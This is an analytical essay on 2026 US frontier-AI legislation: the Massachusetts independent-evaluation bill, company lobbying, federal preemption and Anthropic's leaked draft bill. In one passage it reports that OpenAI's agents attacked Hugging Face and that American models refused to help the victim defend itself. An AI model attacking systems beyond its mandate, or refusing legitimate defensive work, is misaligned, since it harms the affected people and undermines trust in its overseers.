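On 24 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would make large frontier developers hire outsiders to judge how dangerous their models are, at least once every 120 days. Anthropic supports the requirement. OpenAI and Google oppose it, and OpenAI has asked legislators to instead copy the Illinois law, which it supported in the spring. The case tests whether one developer's support is enough to pass a strict law when a rival says it would accept a milder one. As of 3 December, six legislators were still negotiating the bill.

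### What the Senate text requires

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3228* (2026) uses the same thresholds as the other three states, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It also keeps California's idea of a catastrophic risk, with a minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The fines match those in Illinois and New York. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, as in California, but would have to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt.

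Large developers would also have to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover a company's released models and any internal models that are materially more capable. The company would have to support its assessment of the remaining risk with enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

An independent evaluator checks that conclusion. The company must give the evaluator unredacted documents, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator assesses each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models can automate AI research. It reviews the company's risk report, judges whether the redactions were appropriate, and states whether it disagrees with any of the claims. The evaluator publishes its own report within 30 days of delivering it to the company, with redactions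 only for reasons such as trade secrets and national security.

Massachusetts could not use an evaluator's findings to block a model, however damning they were, and a developer could release a model before any evaluator had seen it. It is also unclear whether the state could fine a developer for failing to hire an evaluator. The penalty section covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but not this failure. The attorney general might argue that a company without an evaluation had also failed to publish the required link to one.

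The proposal's timetable also has problems. One clause starts the evaluations on 1 January 2027, but another brings the whole chapter into force on 1 July 2027. The attorney general has a year to produce a plan that includes standards for qualified evaluators, so the first evaluations could fall due before those standards exist.

### Audits and evaluations

The Massachusetts bill includes a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois and adds the evaluation.

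| | Compliance audit (Illinois and the Massachusetts bill) | Independent evaluation (the Massachusetts bill only) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company do what it promised and publish what the law requires? | How dangerous are the models, and is the company's own assessment sound? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Unredacted documents | Unredacted documents, the most capable models, and answers to questions |
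| Who publishes the report | The developer, with a summary | The evaluator, with a link from the developer |

A company with a weak framework could pass every Illinois audit, but an evaluator could still find its models dangerous. Companies would also gain less from writing vague frameworks, since the evaluator doesn't depend on the framework's wording.

In *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan (2026) that the Illinois audit was like an annual inspection of a car's brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like dismantling the engine and putting it back together every few months.

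He is right that an evaluation goes much deeper than an audit, but his comparison makes the audit sound stricter than it is and the evaluation more disruptive. A car inspector applies the state's standards, while an Illinois auditor mostly applies the AI company's own. An evaluation also need not take a model out of service, as dismantling an engine does a car, because the evaluator can test one copy while customers use others. The costs are the evaluator's fee, the computing it uses, and the time staff spend answering its questions. None of the companies appears to have published an estimate of them.

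### Anthropic against OpenAI and Google

Ryan reports that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez wrote that the proposal would raise safety standards without stopping innovation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which worked on earlier state laws, also support it.

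Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill suggests that it does not expect the required work to cripple it, and is better evidence of this than its endorsement of SB 53 was. The California law mostly required companies to publish what they already wrote about themselves. The Massachusetts bill would let an outsider publicly contradict Anthropic three times a year, and Anthropic would have to show that outsider its most capable models, including unreleased ones.

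But Anthropic could also gain from the bill. Published evaluations would let customers and regulators compare developers, and Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, presumably expects to compare well. A developer that already works closely with outside testers would have less to change than one that does not. Supporting the bill also places little burden on Anthropic unless the provision becomes law. Anthropic did not support the New York bill of June 2025, which banned some releases. The Massachusetts bill exposes companies to criticism but leaves release decisions to them, which is closer to what Anthropic has usually asked for.

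The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* revealed Google's position on 3 September. Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, which would leave results and compliance uncertain, according to a summary of that report, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Meta made the same complaint about SB 1047 in 2024. The objection is stronger against an evaluation than against an audit, because two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk. The start dates in the Senate text make the problem worse. Still, a wrong verdict would not block a release or lead directly to a fine, though it would embarrass the company. The state can therefore tolerate less precise tests than it could if it were licensing models.

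### OpenAI's August letters

OpenAI wrote to the negotiating committee and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, on 18 and 19 August, according to Shopifreaks. It asked Massachusetts to adopt a requirement like Illinois's, with annual third-party audits. PYMNTS quotes the warning that "fragmented oversight" around the country would be an "unhappy result". OpenAI said afterwards that it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Fowler also told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion".

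Confusion is a weak objection to this provision. No other state requires evaluations, so the provision would add a burden for developers but wouldn't conflict with another state's evaluation rules. OpenAI's concern makes more sense if it is about later laws in other states. If Massachusetts and five other states each required evaluations, with different intervals and qualifications for evaluators, companies would face a patchwork of rules. Massachusetts could reduce that risk by accepting an equivalent evaluation done for another state or the federal government. The Senate text accepts equivalent federal rules for incident reports but not for evaluations.

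Lehane had set out the argument about federal expertise on 15 July, nine days before the Senate vote. He wrote that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews" or end up "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country". Under the Massachusetts bill, private evaluators rather than state officials would test models, and the evaluators could not decide on a release on anyone's behalf. But the attorney general would have to decide which evaluators are qualified, which is itself a technical judgement. Private evaluators may also lack the classified information that federal experts use to assess whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon.

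OpenAI objects to a state requiring outside testing, not to the testing itself. Lehane wants federal experts to lead the evaluation of the most advanced systems, and OpenAI has called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", which goes much further than the Massachusetts text. This objection deserves to be taken more seriously than if OpenAI had fought every state law. Because OpenAI accepted the audit in Illinois, it can say that it distinguishes reasonable burdens from unreasonable ones, though it can no longer say that any state law would be unbearable.

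### The race objection without China

The passages of OpenAI's letters that reporters have published do not mention China. OpenAI's letter on SB 53 a year earlier had relied on the threat from Chinese rivals.

OpenAI has kept much of the reasoning, though. Ryan reports OpenAI's warning that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks legislators fear. In this argument, attackers replace Chinese developers. Neither group waits for an evaluator, so delaying American defenders helps the other side. In July Lehane had written about getting tools to "the good guys" so that they could defend themselves against "bad actors". The cybersecurity claim is narrower than the one about China and easier to test, because a legislator can ask which model would have reached defenders late, and by how much.

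The Senate text gives OpenAI little support on that point. Evaluations follow a calendar rather than a release schedule, so a company can give a cyber-defence model to hospitals and banks before an evaluator has looked at it. The bill could still delay releases indirectly, because the staff who answer an evaluator's questions may be the ones preparing the next release, and because a company might hold back a model to avoid a bad public report. Supporters of the bill would probably welcome the second kind of delay, since a company that fears what an outsider will find has a reason to check the model again.

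Federal reviews have caused more obvious trouble. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), a group of U.S. senators complained that uncertainty over the administration's model reviews "creates an opening for the PRC". They pointed to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June, after which a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled. Their argument applies to a reviewer that can suspend a model for an unpredictable time. Massachusetts would have no such power, and its schedule would be known in advance. OpenAI wants to move evaluations to the federal government, which had recently stopped a release, although Lehane has asked for that process to have clear standards and timelines.

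Both sides can cite a recent attack. PYMNTS notes growing concern about rogue AI agents after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The senators describe what appears to be the same incident, and say the victim had to defend itself with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. That supports OpenAI's view that defenders need capable models quickly. But a developer's own system also did damage, which is one of the dangers the evaluations are meant to detect.

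A supporter of the race objection could make a better argument based on security. Evaluators would regularly get access to unredacted safety documents and the most capable models, and every additional person with access is another target for Chinese espionage. The Senate text lets a developer forbid copying and note-taking and require evaluators to work on the developer's premises. Those precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a small new evaluation firm may be easier to infiltrate than the laboratory.

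### Finegold, Healey and the House

Finegold has moved towards the industry's position. According to the Massachusetts Legislature, his earlier bill would have required a "killswitch" on the highest-risk models and made their developers submit safety protocols to the attorney general. A later committee version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630*, already used definitions close to California's. A late amendment by Senator Rush added the risk reports, audits and evaluations to a milder text, as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), dated 23 July, shows. Senators passed the whole $575.4 million package just after midnight, the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported. The companies had little time to object before the vote, which may explain why OpenAI's letters came in August.

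In the autumn, Finegold still thought that regulating AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards while supporting innovation. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reported his remarks from an Axios event. Anthropic's logo was on the backdrop, which suggests that the company sponsored the event. The possible sponsorship is relevant because Finegold is negotiating a provision Anthropic wants, but he had proposed a tougher bill before Anthropic praised this one.

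Governor Maura Healey left the AI safeguards out of her own economic development proposal. Ryan describes Healey's office as courting the AI industry and trying to stop startup founders from leaving the state, and Healey was running for re-election in November. The omission doesn't show that she opposes the evaluations. The startups she wants to keep would not have to pay for them, because the duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Senate's bill also offers $75 million in grants for developing and using AI, so she could promote the industry while regulating its largest companies.

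The House is the larger obstacle. It passed its own version of the economic package 148 to 2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). That version has no frontier AI provisions, although the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would have added safety frameworks. The margin is therefore evidence of support for the economic package, but not of the House's position on evaluations.

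### The negotiations

Both chambers appointed negotiators on 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, lists three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives. Legislators once had to finish such bills by the end of July, but Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, explains that new rules let them hold formal sessions later. Progress has been slow. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). On 3 December the House's chief negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said that legislators might not finish all twelve bills in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

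If the evaluations survive the negotiations, Massachusetts will be the first state to enact a frontier AI duty over the open opposition of both OpenAI and Google. That would be the strongest evidence so far that one dissenting developer can be enough to get such a law passed, although Finegold's seat on the committee would also have helped. If the negotiators substitute the Illinois audit, OpenAI will have won by offering a law it could accept, a tactic that would have worked better than warning about China.

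If the package fails, that will reveal much less, because it also contains housing measures and a controversial change to a voter-approved tax rebate law. Either could defeat it without anyone having decided against the evaluations. The session ends on 5 January 2027 and unfinished bills do not carry over, so Finegold would have to introduce a new bill.

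## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Opponents of state AI laws also made the China race argument in Washington. Congress can override, or preempt, state law, so an argument that failed in Sacramento or Albany could still succeed there. The argument also suits federal politicians better, because Congress and the president are responsible for national security and relations with China. Supporters of preemption tried to get it through Congress in 2025, and President Trump then attempted part of it by executive order. Anthropic opposed the attempts in Congress, but in October 2026 Politico revealed that the company had been circulating a federal bill that would override some of the state laws it had supported.

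### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium would have blocked laws on automated hiring as well as frontier AI laws, and it came with no federal rules to replace them. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, tied it to federal broadband money, which states would risk losing if they kept regulating AI.

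Cruz presented the moratorium as a way to win the AI race with China. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. Google, Meta and Microsoft registered no position on SB 53 that September, though the moratorium they had sought a few months earlier would have stopped California from enforcing it. They may have stayed quiet on SB 53 because they preferred to fight state laws in Washington, not because they thought the law was harmless.

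Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in a newspaper opinion article that June. According to the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*, he argued that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year freeze was "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead. But he did not dispute the argument that state laws could help China. He described the moratorium's aim as preventing inconsistent state laws that could burden companies or weaken America's position against China, and wrote, "I am sympathetic to these concerns."

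On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, adopting an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The margin overstates how unpopular the moratorium was. Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights, but she abandoned the deal at the last moment. After that the moratorium had no chance, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

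Opposition from state governments explains the collapse better than the division within the industry does. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium, as had seventeen Republican governors. They were defending powers they already used, for example to protect children and consumers. Blackburn's state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. These objections did not depend on whether regulation helps China or on what any AI company thought of it. Anthropic's dissent let opponents say that the industry was not unanimous, but the breadth of the moratorium gave senators many other reasons to reject it. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether senators still believed the China race argument. Cruz, who listed China among the moratorium's enemies, certainly did.

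### The executive order of December 2025

An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed that autumn. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal without Congress. The order describes the United States as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI, so the race objection became the official reason for acting against state laws. BABL AI's *U.S. Justice Department Forms AI Litigation Task Force to Challenge State Laws* (2026) quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome" national policy that would secure American "dominance across many domains".

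A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the order required the Attorney General to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal law, or was otherwise unlawful. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. According to S&P Global (2026), it directed the department to restrict access to billions of dollars in broadband funding for states that kept such laws.

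The legal arguments against state frontier AI laws look weak. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law that could override them. The interstate commerce claim is hard to win against a law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of its costs fell on farmers elsewhere. The order's strongest argument is probably free speech. The order asks the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and California's and New York's laws consist largely of disclosure requirements. Both laws let companies withhold trade secrets, but that would not fully answer a compelled speech argument.

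Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026 (Lee, 2026). It had not filed a lawsuit when the law firm Baker Botts reviewed the order's upcoming deadlines in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The firm explains that this was partly because the Commerce Department first had to identify the state laws, in a list due by 11 March.

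States kept legislating after the order. Governor Hochul signed the final text of New York's law later that March, and Illinois enacted its own in July, with Republican votes.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House to set federal rules for frontier AI. Senators were holding bipartisan talks on another bill, but in September *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes about how far it should go. These efforts gave companies another route to preemption, and because it came with federal duties, it could attract people who had opposed the moratorium.

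In June, Anthropic said in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough, and asked for outside evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. Its proposed rules would apply above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. They would cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic opposed any federal override of state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as this framework, and said preemption should be "surgical".

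On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe its terms, which fall short of the June framework in several places.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
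|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Governments and industry should set standards for them | No standards or licences; evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Dangerous models | The government should be able to block or deter their release, with safeguards against misuse | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that the risk is imminent |
| State laws | Congress should override them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
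| Later changes | Start lightly and adapt as models improve | The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

Anthropic's draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which the company had supported by the time they were signed. It would probably also have overridden the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts, because it would have barred states from regulating outside evaluation. Anthropic publicly backed the Massachusetts proposal in September, while its draft was circulating. The company could argue that a federal evaluation requirement would make the state one unnecessary, though its draft, unlike the Massachusetts proposal, would not set standards for evaluators.

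The draft's preemption provisions were mostly similar to those of the FRONTIER Act, which would also override the three state laws but spare subjects such as child safety. Hashim notes that Anthropic went further in one respect, by proposing to bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

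Critics disliked the enforcement provisions even more. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. His objection is only partly fair, since the department would already have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. But a judge might well hesitate to make such a technical finding alone.

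### Anthropic's reply and its promise of changes

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces much of his reply. Cimino said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said a new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that the draft took its risk thresholds from California's law.

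Cimino justified preemption by saying that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't restrict regulation, and that national standards made sense for disclosure and incident reporting. He did not rely on competition with China, the reason the industry gave for the moratorium. Anthropic was therefore willing to trade state power for a federal law, though the outcome for the states could have been much the same as under the moratorium.

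Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, wrote that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic said it required before Congress overrode state laws. Cimino had compared the court procedure with the procedures for urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz replied that a court can order an immediate halt in such cases without first notifying the employer. He concluded that Anthropic was putting its business interests first. Hashim suggested a more sympathetic motive as well, that the federal government had already targeted Anthropic and the company wanted protection from it. The administration had suspended two Anthropic models in June, an example of the harm an unpredictable review could do.

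On 30 November Amodei published a letter to Congress proposing five kinds of AI safety rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A week later Amodei defended the company's record in a long post on X, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published in translation as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He admitted that the draft was too broad on preemption and that Anthropic should not have presented it as a complete bill. He also said that he had not read it, because the company was not seriously trying to pass it.

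That excuse is plausible but not very reassuring, since congressional offices had asked for the text and could have used it. Amodei made a better case for involving the courts. He argued that agencies with unlimited power to block products are often less careful than agencies that must justify their decisions, so a rule that sounds lenient may be strict in practice. He acknowledged that this argument suited Anthropic. The argument is reasonable as a point about consistency, but a disciplined process can still be too slow for a model that is already causing harm.

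Amodei's most important change was to say that federal law should serve mainly as a floor, letting states impose stricter rules, and that Anthropic would support or seek to amend bills accordingly. If he means it, Anthropic is now willing to accept different rules in different states, which is what the patchwork argument warns against. Anthropic has promised changes but has not published a revised bill, so it is too early to say whether its lobbyists will insist on the floor if a senator offers a strong federal law in exchange for a ceiling.

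### "Not a safe AI company"

The leak had already damaged Anthropic's standing among safety advocates. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as "on the defensive". On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They argued that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

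*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes the centre as one of the signatories, but the centre's own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says the centre led the effort. The newsletter reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The same day, the Future of Life Institute (2026) made a similar accusation in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's share sale still went ahead, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

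The signatories disagreed about regulation. They included Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction; Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for arguing that AI should advance as fast as possible; and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who now runs another AI company. This breadth makes it harder to dismiss the signatories as one faction, but it also makes "self-serving regulation" ambiguous. To someone like Verdon, the phrase could mean state laws that burden Anthropic's rivals, which is close to David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture. Many safety advocates would take it to mean the leaked draft, which they considered too weak to restrain Anthropic.

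In the statement, the signatories do not name a law, explain which complaint they are making, or discuss China or the cost of compliance. Their strongest charge is about Anthropic's conduct in developing AI, and even if it is correct, it doesn't show that SB 53 is expensive.

### What Anthropic's word is still worth

Anthropic's evidence on the cost of compliance has held up. The company proposed federal duties that would add outside evaluation and security requirements to California's, so it evidently does not expect duties like SB 53's to cripple it. Critics could reply that evaluators who certify themselves would not be much of a burden, and that the leaked draft therefore proves little. But if Anthropic puts its business first, as these critics allege, it is less likely to endorse a law that would seriously damage that business.

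In the text that 凤凰网 published, Amodei says that Anthropic looks for the strongest bill it thinks can pass, and that SB 53's authors had to compromise until at least one large developer besides Anthropic was neutral. He says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version earlier. Anthropic's endorsement of a bill therefore reflects both its opinion of the law's burden and its guess about what other companies will tolerate. If his account is accurate, Anthropic would have accepted stricter requirements than SB 53's, which supports its claim that the law is manageable. It also means that the company's support for a mild bill does not imply that it would oppose a stricter one.

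Anthropic's position is much weaker evidence on whether states should be the ones to regulate. It opposed the moratorium because Congress was offering nothing in return, and its draft shows it was prepared to give up important state powers for a federal law that many safety advocates considered inadequate. This supports the race objection's premise about federal action more than it undermines it. Amodei's promise of a federal floor would change this, but a promise made under criticism deserves less weight than a bill that Anthropic defends when doing so loses it an ally in Congress.

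Amodei's opposition to the moratorium deserves more weight because it hurt Anthropic politically. He attributes the hostility of some government departments partly to the company's willingness to fight for state laws, and White House officials had attacked it publicly. This suggests that Anthropic cared about preserving some state regulation. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, legislators can also test its claims about compliance costs. American securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, so an expense serious enough to slow Anthropic's work should appear in its filings. However, companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, and an actual figure for compliance spending would be more useful than another endorsement.

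## How a divided industry changes what a legislator should believe

Few legislators can work out what a frontier AI law would cost a lab, so they have to ask people with a stake in the answer. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and several conclude that biased advice can be useful to an official who knows the direction of the bias. A legislator should therefore learn more from a divided industry than from a united one. How much more depends on each company's reasons for its position, and research on lobbying suggests that bills often pass or fail for reasons other than what companies tell legislators.

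### Advice from people with a stake

Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) models a rational decision maker whose advisers can be wrong. He found that under certain reasonable conditions she should seek out advisers who share her leanings, though people usually consider this a weakness. This holds even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice.

*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) shows why by applying Calvert's model to foreign policy. If an adviser known to favour a policy warns against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser's warning would not have conveyed. Anthropic's criticism of New York's RAISE bill was a warning of this kind.

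Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, turned Calvert's problem into a game with explicit payoffs. If an official adopts a project, she gains p + ε and her adviser gains a + ε, where p and a are their own leanings towards the project. Only the adviser knows the effect ε, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −t and t. The adviser can only answer yes or no, and says yes whenever its own gain would not be negative. After a no, the official knows that ε is below −a, so its expected value is −(t + a)/2.

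Suppose t = 10 and p = 2, numbers chosen only for illustration. An adviser with the same leaning as the official (a = 2) says no only when ε is below −2. In those cases ε averages −6, so the official expects to lose 4 and drops the project. A hostile adviser with a = −7 says no whenever ε is below 7. In those cases ε averages only −1.5, so the official still expects to gain 0.5 and is right to ignore the advice. A trade association that fights nearly every AI bill is much like the hostile adviser.

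In this version of the game, the best adviser has exactly the same leaning as the official. By that reasoning, Newsom did well to appoint his own working group after vetoing SB 1047, because he could choose people whose priorities were close to his.

*A Model of Expertise* (2001), by the economists Krishna and Morgan, considers an official who is advised by two experts. The experts know all the facts, lean in known directions and speak one after the other. If both lean the same way, the official gains nothing by hearing both. If they lean in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and a debate with rebuttals can lead them to reveal everything they know.

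All eight associations behind the California Chamber of Commerce's March 2024 letter opposed SB 1047, so by this reasoning a senator could have learned as much from the least hostile one as from all eight. The model's assumption that experts know everything is too strong here, because different associations may know different things and nobody knew how a court would interpret "reasonable care". There was also no debate between OpenAI and Anthropic, which sent their main letters on SB 1047 on the same day without responding to each other.

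Consulting more advisers can leave a leader worse off. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to stop consulting the loyal one, because that keeps the informed one truthful.

### An invented example

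The size of these effects is easier to judge with numbers. The ones below are invented and describe no real company.

An official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a law is a serious handicap, meaning that it would make American developers lose a great deal of money or time. The chance that a developer would endorse the law is 10 percent if it is a serious handicap and 40 percent if it is not. Among 100 such laws, 50 would be serious handicaps. The developer would endorse 5 of those and 20 of the others. Only 5 of the 25 endorsed laws would be serious handicaps, so an endorsement should lower the official's estimate to 20 percent.

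Suppose instead that the developer might gain by burdening its rivals, as David Sacks alleged of Anthropic, and would therefore endorse 30 percent of the harmful laws. The endorsement then lowers her belief that the law is harmful only to 43 percent. This happens even without proof of regulatory capture, as long as she thinks it likely enough to raise the 10 percent to 30.

A legislator learns little from the opposition of a company that opposes nearly everything. If the company would oppose a law 95 percent of the time when the claim is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false, its opposition raises her belief in the claim only from 50 to 54 percent.

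| What the official hears | Chance if the law is a serious handicap | Chance if it is not | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by a developer with nothing to gain | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Endorsement by a developer that might gain from burdening rivals | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| Opposition from a company that opposes nearly everything | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| No opposition from that same company | 5% | 20% | 20% |

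The last row shows that a habitual opponent's silence should change the official's mind as much as a clean endorsement would. Google's absence from the lists on SB 53 may be weaker evidence, because companies also stay quiet for other reasons, such as leaving the fight to a trade association or saving their effort for Washington. If those reasons would keep the company quiet on 40 percent of harmful laws and 50 percent of harmless ones, its silence lowers her belief that the law is harmful only from 50 percent to 44 percent.

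If the official hears from one endorser and one habitual opponent, each speaking independently, her estimate ends at 23 percent when the endorser has nothing to gain and at 47 percent when it might. The same industry split can therefore change her estimate a lot or hardly at all. This is why Anthropic's motives were worth arguing about, even for people with no interest in the company.

The number of opponents matters less than whether they judged the bill independently. If five habitual opponents had each studied it separately, their opposition would raise a legislator's belief that the law is a serious handicap from 50 to 70 percent. If all five had signed one organisation's draft, she should count them as a single opponent, which would raise her belief only to 54 percent. Her starting point also matters a great deal. An official who was 90 percent sure that the law was a serious handicap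 would still be 69 percent sure after the clean endorsement, so two reasonable legislators could hear the same testimony and vote differently.

The race objection also requires that Chinese developers escape a similar burden and that the lead America loses matters to its security. Suppose the official gives those two premises probabilities of 80 and 70 percent and treats all three as independent. The chance that all three hold falls from 28 percent before the endorsement to 11 percent after it, although she has learned nothing about Chinese laboratories and should not have changed her opinion of them.

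She can reuse her 80 and 70 percent estimates for the next bill, but she has to estimate the cost again. An official can therefore reject the race objection to a disclosure law and accept it against a law that bans some releases without contradicting themselves.

### California voters and the insurance industry

People use interested parties as a guide, at least in elections. In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing insurance initiatives. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters and found that some who knew little about the initiatives, but knew the insurance industry's position on each, voted much like well-informed voters. A later reanalysis of his data, with a stricter score for knowledge, found a weaker version of the same pattern. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's positions came within about 8 percentage points of well-informed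 voters on every initiative, while those who didn't differed by as much as 36.

The insurers' position was a good guide because everybody could see what they stood to gain, and voters who distrusted them could vote the other way. The industry ran a $60 million campaign and lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. Proposition 103, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's measure to regulate rates, got 51.1 percent of the vote. The industry's no-fault proposal got 25.3 percent and its limit on lawyers' fees got 46.7 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Final Election Vote Returns*.

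Harry Miller, an insurer, also broke with his industry in that fight. He sponsored Proposition 101, which combined lower rates with limits on claims. It received 13.3 percent of the vote, the lowest share of the five measures. The measure's contents may explain that, but Miller's break with the other insurers clearly wasn't enough to win voters over.

Lupia's (1991) dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, had used a mathematical model, the insurance survey and laboratory experiments to set out the conditions under which such cues work. In the model, poorly informed voters reliably get what the majority would want with full information only if they have enough chances to follow other participants who are credible. Without certain kinds of information, rational voters can even choose the outcome they like least, which gives well-funded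 interests a chance to manipulate them.

When AI companies disagree, the industry's position is a harder cue to read, because a legislator has to know which company is speaking and why. Two legislators may also draw opposite lessons from the same endorsement. One who fears for American competitiveness may conclude that the law is tolerable, while one who fears the companies may conclude that it could be too weak. Legislators depend less on cues than the voters of 1988 did, because they have staff and hearings.

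### United industries often lose

Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, analysed postwar American lawmaking and found that even a united business community loses its legislative battles unless the public is on its side. This contradicts the first half of the common-sense view that a united industry gets its way and a divided one doesn't. Smith explains that the issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media attention, which makes representatives more responsive to their constituents. He argues that companies gain the most influence by working with think tanks and similar groups to shape what the public believes government should do.

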